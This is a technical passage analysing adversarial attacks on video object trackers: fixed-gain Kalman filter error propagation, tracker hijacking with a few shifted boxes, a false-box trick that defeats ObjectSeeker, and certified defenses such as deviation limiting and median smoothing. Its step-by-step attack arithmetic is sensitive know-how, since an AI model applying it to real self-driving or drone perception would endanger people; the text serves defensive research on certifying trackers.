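The Kalman filter that predicts the vehicle's position also controls how far each new box moves the track. For every box it computes a gain, the share of the difference between box and prediction that it adds to the estimate. The gain depends on the filter's own uncertainty and on the assumed noise of the detector. If a box arrives in every frame and the noise settings stay constant, the gain settles to a constant too, which gives a simpler filter with fixed gains. In one direction, with time counted in frames, it works like this:

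1. Predicted position = old position + old velocity.
2. Deviation = detected position − predicted position.
3. New position = predicted position + 0.6 × deviation.
4. New velocity = old velocity + 0.2 × deviation.

The gains 0.6 and 0.2 are illustrative. Suppose the track is perfect, and in one frame the attacker shifts the box by 20 pixels. The position is then wrong by 12 pixels and the velocity by 4 pixels a frame. What happens next depends on the following frames:

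| Frames after the shifted box | Position error if the detector finds the vehicle each time | Position error if it misses the vehicle each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 16 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 20 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 32 |
| 10 | −0.1 | 52 |

Correct boxes remove almost all of the error within five frames. Without them, the filter keeps adding the false velocity, and after ten frames the track is 52 pixels from the vehicle.

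That distance matters because the tracker matches boxes near its prediction. For two 160-by-80-pixel boxes, the IoU falls below 0.3 when one is more than 43 pixels to the side of the other, or more than 86 pixels ahead or behind. These distances define the matching gate. If the 20-pixel shift was sideways, the real vehicle is outside the gate after seven misses. The track is then useless, even though the tracker would keep it through 29 misses.

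A full Kalman filter's uncertainty grows with every missed detection, so it gives the first box after a gap more weight. This speeds up recovery if the box is correct and does more damage if it is false.

### False boxes in certified frames

An attacker can shift the box even in a certified frame. ObjectSeeker discards a masked box if more than 60% of it lies inside a box of the same class from the unmasked frame, where the attacker may control every box. A false vehicle box of the right size, shifted 31 pixels to the side, covers 49 of the vehicle's 80 rows, or 61%. It also covers 61% of each fragment, so ObjectSeeker drops both and returns only the false box. That box overlaps the vehicle, so the certificate holds. The track's position is now wrong by 18.6 pixels and its velocity by 6.2 pixels a frame, and after only three misses the real vehicle is outside the gate. Xiang and colleagues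 do not discuss this case, because their guarantee covers detection, not position.

Even if the detector always returned a perfect box for the vehicle, an attacker who can add false boxes could still make the tracker lose it. Suppose the predicted box is 2 pixels to the right of the vehicle. A false box slightly less than 2 pixels to the right of the prediction overlaps it more than the real box does, so a tracker that matches by overlap picks the false one. The next prediction is then about 3.6 pixels off, which lets the attacker use a larger shift. After five consecutive frames of this, the prediction is about 53 pixels off and the real box no longer matches it.

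A tracker can also match a real object's box to the wrong track. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that makes two people exchange identities when their paths cross. The exchange can last until the end of the video. The paper reports a success rate above 95% against FairMOT and ByteTrack on three standard collections of pedestrian video, with about four attacked frames on average. FairMOT compares people's appearance as well as their positions, and part of the attack targets only the appearance features. The attack makes small changes to the image instead of using a patch, so its success rate does not carry over to the patch on the roof. But the failure matters for the drone, because a proof that the detector finds both vehicles in every frame would not stop the tracker from following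 the wrong one after they pass each other.

Optimized patches can cause such errors too. In *PapMOT*, the attack on ByteTrack depended heavily on one training term, which the paper credits with disrupting the match between boxes and tracks. The attack scored 7.2 on the paper's main measure without that term and 52.6 without a different one. In the paper's physical tests, covering part of a target was not enough, since plain white and black patches and a real picture, all 50 by 50 centimeters, did not change the target's identity number.

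### Tracker hijacking

The best-known attack on the filter is tracker hijacking, from *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*. It removes the target's box from the detector's output and adds a similar box slightly to one side, near enough to match the existing track. This gives the track a false velocity, so when the attack stops, the real box is too far from the predicted position to match. With the recommended settings for 30 frames a second, the false track can survive for 60 more frames, and the real object has no track until the detector has found it in six frames.

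The study used the YOLOv3 detector, IoU matching and a standard Kalman filter. The researchers sampled 100 driving clips from the Berkeley Deep Drive collection and selected 20 by hand. In ten, the attack had to move a parked car's track into the road, and in the other ten, it had to move the track of a car ahead off the road. An attack counted as successful if the car's real box matched no existing track once the attack had stopped. Three attacked frames were nearly always enough, and one frame was enough in 50% of cases with one filter noise setting and 30% with another. An attack that only hid the car succeeded in at most about 25% of cases unless it lasted long enough for the tracker to delete the track.

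The fixed-gain filter shows why so few frames are enough. Let G be the width of the gate, and suppose a false box appears at its edge. The position error becomes 0.6G and grows by 0.2G a frame. After two misses, the prediction for the next frame is off by 1.2G, so the real box can't match. The attack therefore takes three frames, whatever the size of G.

These results demonstrate the attack but don't estimate how well a printed patch would work. The researchers edited recorded video and computed new patch pixels for each attacked frame, which would require a screen on the vehicle rather than a print. They left physical tests to future work, and *ControlLoc* (2024) later presented a physical-world hijacking attack. Hijacking may also be less effective against newer trackers, since Lin and colleagues found that it succeeded much less often against ByteTrack than their own attack did, especially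 in crowds.

### A repair for the filter

Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) proposed a defense with a proof in *A Certifiable Security Patch for Object Tracking in Self-Driving Systems*, where "patch" means a software fix. They first examined the tracker in Apollo, Baidu's open-source system for self-driving cars, which combines a camera with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. The LiDAR dominates, so if a track matches a camera box but no LiDAR box, Apollo counts the frame as a miss. An attacker therefore only needs to manipulate the LiDAR detections. In a simulator, Pan and colleagues shifted the box of a car driving straight ahead in the next lane, then hid it for several frames. Apollo braked hard because it predicted that the car was moving sideways toward it.

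They blame the Kalman filter, which they say gives an observation more weight the further it lies from the prediction. But the formulas in their appendix compute the gain from the filter's uncertainty and the assumed noise, not from the observation. In the fixed-gain example, the filter adds 60% of the deviation to the position whether the deviation is 20 pixels or 40. One very wrong box can move the track very far because the correction grows in proportion to the deviation, without any limit.

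To fix this, the tracker records recent deviations separately for each direction, discards the most extreme ones and fits a probability distribution to the rest. It uses this distribution to set a limit, δ_max, that 95% of normal deviations should stay below, and reduces any larger deviation to that limit. With δ_max = 5 pixels, the 20-pixel shift counts as 5, so the errors are 3 pixels in position and 1 pixel per frame in velocity. After ten misses, the track is off by 13 pixels instead of 52.

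Pan and colleagues tested the repair with four trackers on 21 KITTI driving sequences. They altered the lists of boxes directly instead of attacking the images or LiDAR data. The table shows how far the attack moved the target's track sideways.

| Tracker | Largest error, original | Largest error, repaired | Average error, original | Average error, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera tracker from the hijacking study | 413 pixels | 196 pixels | 30.85 pixels | 25.69 pixels |
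| Apollo, camera | 126 pixels | 91 pixels | 37.20 pixels | 27.05 pixels |
| AB3DMOT, 3D boxes | 1.71 m | 0.58 m | 0.27 m | 0.09 m |
| Apollo, LiDAR | 4.53 m | 0.30 m | 0.79 m | 0.05 m |

For the two 3D trackers, the repair kept every error below 0.895 meters, the smallest deviation that would place a car ahead off a local road. The two camera trackers, which are most similar to the drone's, improved much less. On the first, the average error fell by only 17%, and the average number of additional frames without a match rose slightly, from 238 to 248. Pan and colleagues note that the repair is not designed to prevent identity switches.

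The results also depend heavily on δ_max. Lowering it to the 90% level reduced AB3DMOT's tracking accuracy without an attack from 0.854 to 0.554. When the tracker did not discard extreme deviations before computing δ_max, the largest error on Apollo's LiDAR tracker was 55.6 meters, far worse than with no repair. This is a concern because a persistent patch could add moderately wrong boxes to the record in every frame and slowly raise δ_max.

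The prototype was also slow. Without the detector, the repaired Apollo tracker processed 23 to 65 frames a second on five sequences, compared with 280 to 842 for the original. On two of the sequences, it ran below the drone's 30 frames a second, though Pan and colleagues had not optimized the code.

### What the proof covers

The attacker in the proof can shift the target's box by a distance λ in a share s of the frames and hide it in a share h. The worst order is to shift first and then hide. The filter's gain is constant, and time is continuous. Large deviations are rare in normal driving. For the repaired filter, Proposition 3 states that the largest error after T frames grows like

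(δ_max / β) · Θ(e^(−βsT)) · hT

where β describes how quickly the filter forgets an error, and Θ means "in proportion to", with the constants left out. The formula for the original filter is the same with λ in place of δ_max. The repair should therefore reduce the error by the factor δ_max/λ, which is one quarter in the example.

This is weaker than a certificate, and without the constants it gives no number of pixels for a particular clip. The error grows with the number of hidden frames, although Pan and colleagues call the bound constant when they compare it with the distances that cause accidents. The exponential factor also appears to be wrong. As printed, it shrinks as the attacker shifts more frames, but the integral in the proof gives 1 − e^(−βsT) at the end of the shifting phase, which rises toward 1.

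The promised reduction holds in the example for one shifted frame but not for four. If the attacker shifts the box by 20 pixels in four consecutive frames and then hides the vehicle for ten, the original fixed-gain filter ends up 53 pixels off, and the repaired filter, with δ_max = 5, ends up 58 pixels off. The original filter reaches the false box quickly, so the later deviations are small or reversed, and its false velocity drops back to 3.1 pixels per frame. The repaired filter approaches the false box slowly, and its false velocity grows by 1 pixel per frame in each of the four frames.

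The proof's error seems to be treating the limited deviation as a small disturbance to a filter that still corrects itself. But while the limit is active, the correction has a fixed size no matter how far the track has drifted. The limit also slows recovery after an attack, because it applies to the real box too.

According to Proposition 2, the repair almost surely changes nothing when there is no attack, because normal deviations exceed δ_max on a set of measure zero. That can't be right if δ_max is the 95% level, because one normal deviation in twenty exceeds that level by design. The tests support the weaker claim that the repair has little effect on accuracy without an attack, since tracking accuracy for AB3DMOT fell by less than 0.01.

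Pan and colleagues assume that an attacker can shift and hide boxes, citing earlier attacks as evidence that patches can do both, but they do not prove a limit on how many frames a patch could affect or how far it could move a box. Their model also leaves out the matching step, new false boxes and changes to other objects' boxes, and they acknowledge that an attacker who controlled several boxes might get around the repair.

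### Bounding the box itself

Any proof about the track needs a limit on how far an attacker can move the vehicle's box. Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020) gave the first such limit they knew of in *Detection as Regression*, using median smoothing. This method builds on randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. Because voting suits labels better than coordinates, median smoothing takes the median of the predicted coordinates instead. It uses the median rather than the average because a few extreme values can move an average a long way but barely affect the median of many values.

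The detector runs on 2,000 copies of the image, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added, and the method takes the median of each box coordinate. If the attack has a norm below ε, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the original noisy values:

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a number of standard deviations. Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, so the limits are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles, widened a little to allow for sampling error. If the vehicle's left edge lies at column 236 or beyond in 92.5% of the noisy copies, and at column 245 or before in 92.5% of them, no attack of that size can move the median edge outside columns 236 to 245. The method then tries all 16 combinations of the extreme edges and certifies the box if even the worst one has an IoU above 0.5 with the true box. This is the kind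 of guarantee that association needs, and it is much stronger than a box that merely touches the vehicle.

A real detector returns a list of boxes whose length and order change with the noise, so Chiang and colleagues group the boxes by label and image region and sort them by position. They also remove most of the noise before detection. The results on COCO are still weak. Even without an attack, the method lowered YOLOv3's average precision from 48.66% to 31.93%, and certified average precision was 4.21%. One known attack lowered recall by only 1.1%, which suggests that the detector is much more robust than the method can prove.

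The bound is far too small for a printed patch. Changing one color value by 0.5 already exceeds the certified norm of 0.36, and the drone's roof patch has a norm of about 55. At that norm, the two percentiles are practically 0 and 100, so the box could be anywhere. The computation also takes 20 seconds per frame with the drone's 10-millisecond detector, or 100 minutes for the ten-second clip.

Chiang and colleagues leave patches to future work and point to a defense for classifiers that processes an image in small pieces. The median suits this approach because it stays within the range of the clean values as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of all the values. If the pieces are strips 20 columns wide, 179 of them touch the drone's vehicle, and the patch touches 83 of those. The other 96 are a narrow majority, so the median of all 179 answers would lie within the range of the clean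 ones. But each strip shows only an eighth of the vehicle's length, and no existing detector is likely to locate all four edges from that.

### Conditions for a certified track

Four conditions together are enough to prove that the drone's tracker keeps a confirmed track on the right vehicle. None of the cited papers contains the derivation below.

1. **Certified frames:** They come often enough that the tracker never deletes the track, and the tracker ignores all boxes in the other frames.
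2. **Box error:** In each certified frame the tracker receives a box of the right size for the vehicle, with its center at most B pixels from the true center.
3. **No rival box:** No other box, false or real, lies inside the matching gate in a certified frame.
4. **Filter response:** Box errors of at most B keep the prediction within some multiple cB of the true position, and (c + 1)B is smaller than the gate.

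The proof is by induction over the certified frames. If every earlier match was correct, the prediction is at most cB from the vehicle and the new box is at most B from the vehicle. The prediction and the box are therefore at most (c + 1)B apart, so the box is inside the gate. No other box is inside the gate, so the tracker matches this one to the track. The proof also needs bounds on the errors in the starting position and velocity, which the same calculation can include.

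The constant c comes from following a single error through the filter. If a box is wrong by one pixel in one frame, and boxes arrive in every frame, the next three predictions are wrong by 0.8, 0.36 and 0.11 pixels. Later errors are small and mostly in the opposite direction. An attacker can choose the direction of each box error so that the resulting prediction errors add up, which makes c the sum of their sizes, about 1.55. The table gives results for gains of 0.6 and 0.2 and the 43-pixel sideways gate.

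| Certified box arrives | Constant c | Largest permitted box error B | IoU of a box shifted that far |
|---|---|---|---|
| In every frame | 1.55 | 16 pixels | 0.67 |
| In every fifth frame | 3.0 | 10 pixels | 0.78 |
| In every tenth frame | 6.7 | 5 pixels | 0.88 |
| In every fourteenth frame or less often | no limit | none | none |

The last row shows that deletion isn't the only limit on the gap between certified frames. Running the masks on every fifteenth frame can prevent deletion, but a filter with these fixed gains becomes unstable at that rate, and its errors grow even if every box is perfect. A Kalman filter that raises its gain after each miss may avoid this, but the proof would then have to use the actual gains for the actual pattern of frames. Irregular patterns need their own calculation even with fixed gains.

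The figures assume a vehicle that moves at constant speed in the image. If the vehicle is 5 meters long and brakes at 5 meters per second squared, the prediction lags by a little under one pixel, and the gate must be wide enough to allow for this error. A sudden camera movement could add much more error unless the tracker corrects for it.

The published proofs cover only parts of this argument, and a brief search found no certified tracker from 2025 or 2026 that fills the gaps.

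| Condition | Published proof | What is missing for the roof patch |
|---|---|---|
| Certified frames | Yes, for each frame separately (ObjectSeeker) | The step from single frames to gaps in a clip, which is simple counting |
| Box error | For changes with a norm below 0.36 (median smoothing), and for an IoU above 0.5 when the patch is far from the object (a variant of ObjectSeeker) | Any limit for a patch on the vehicle |
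| No rival box | None | The whole proof |
| Filter response | A growth rate for a filter with limited deviations (Pan and colleagues), with the errors described above | A sound bound for the tracker's actual filter, which is a routine calculation if the gains are fixed |

Even the ObjectSeeker variant for distant patches would not be enough, because an IoU above 0.5 still allows a correctly sized box to lie 26 pixels to the side of the vehicle, and the table of gaps allows at most 16.

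The gate in these calculations depends only on overlap, but many trackers also use other cues. When appearance features are available, Apollo's camera tracker bases 45% of its matching score on them and only 5% on overlap. Ruling out a rival box then requires bounding the output of a neural network that the patch can influence directly. A tracker that matches by position alone would be much easier to certify, but it would confuse nearby vehicles more often when there is no attack.
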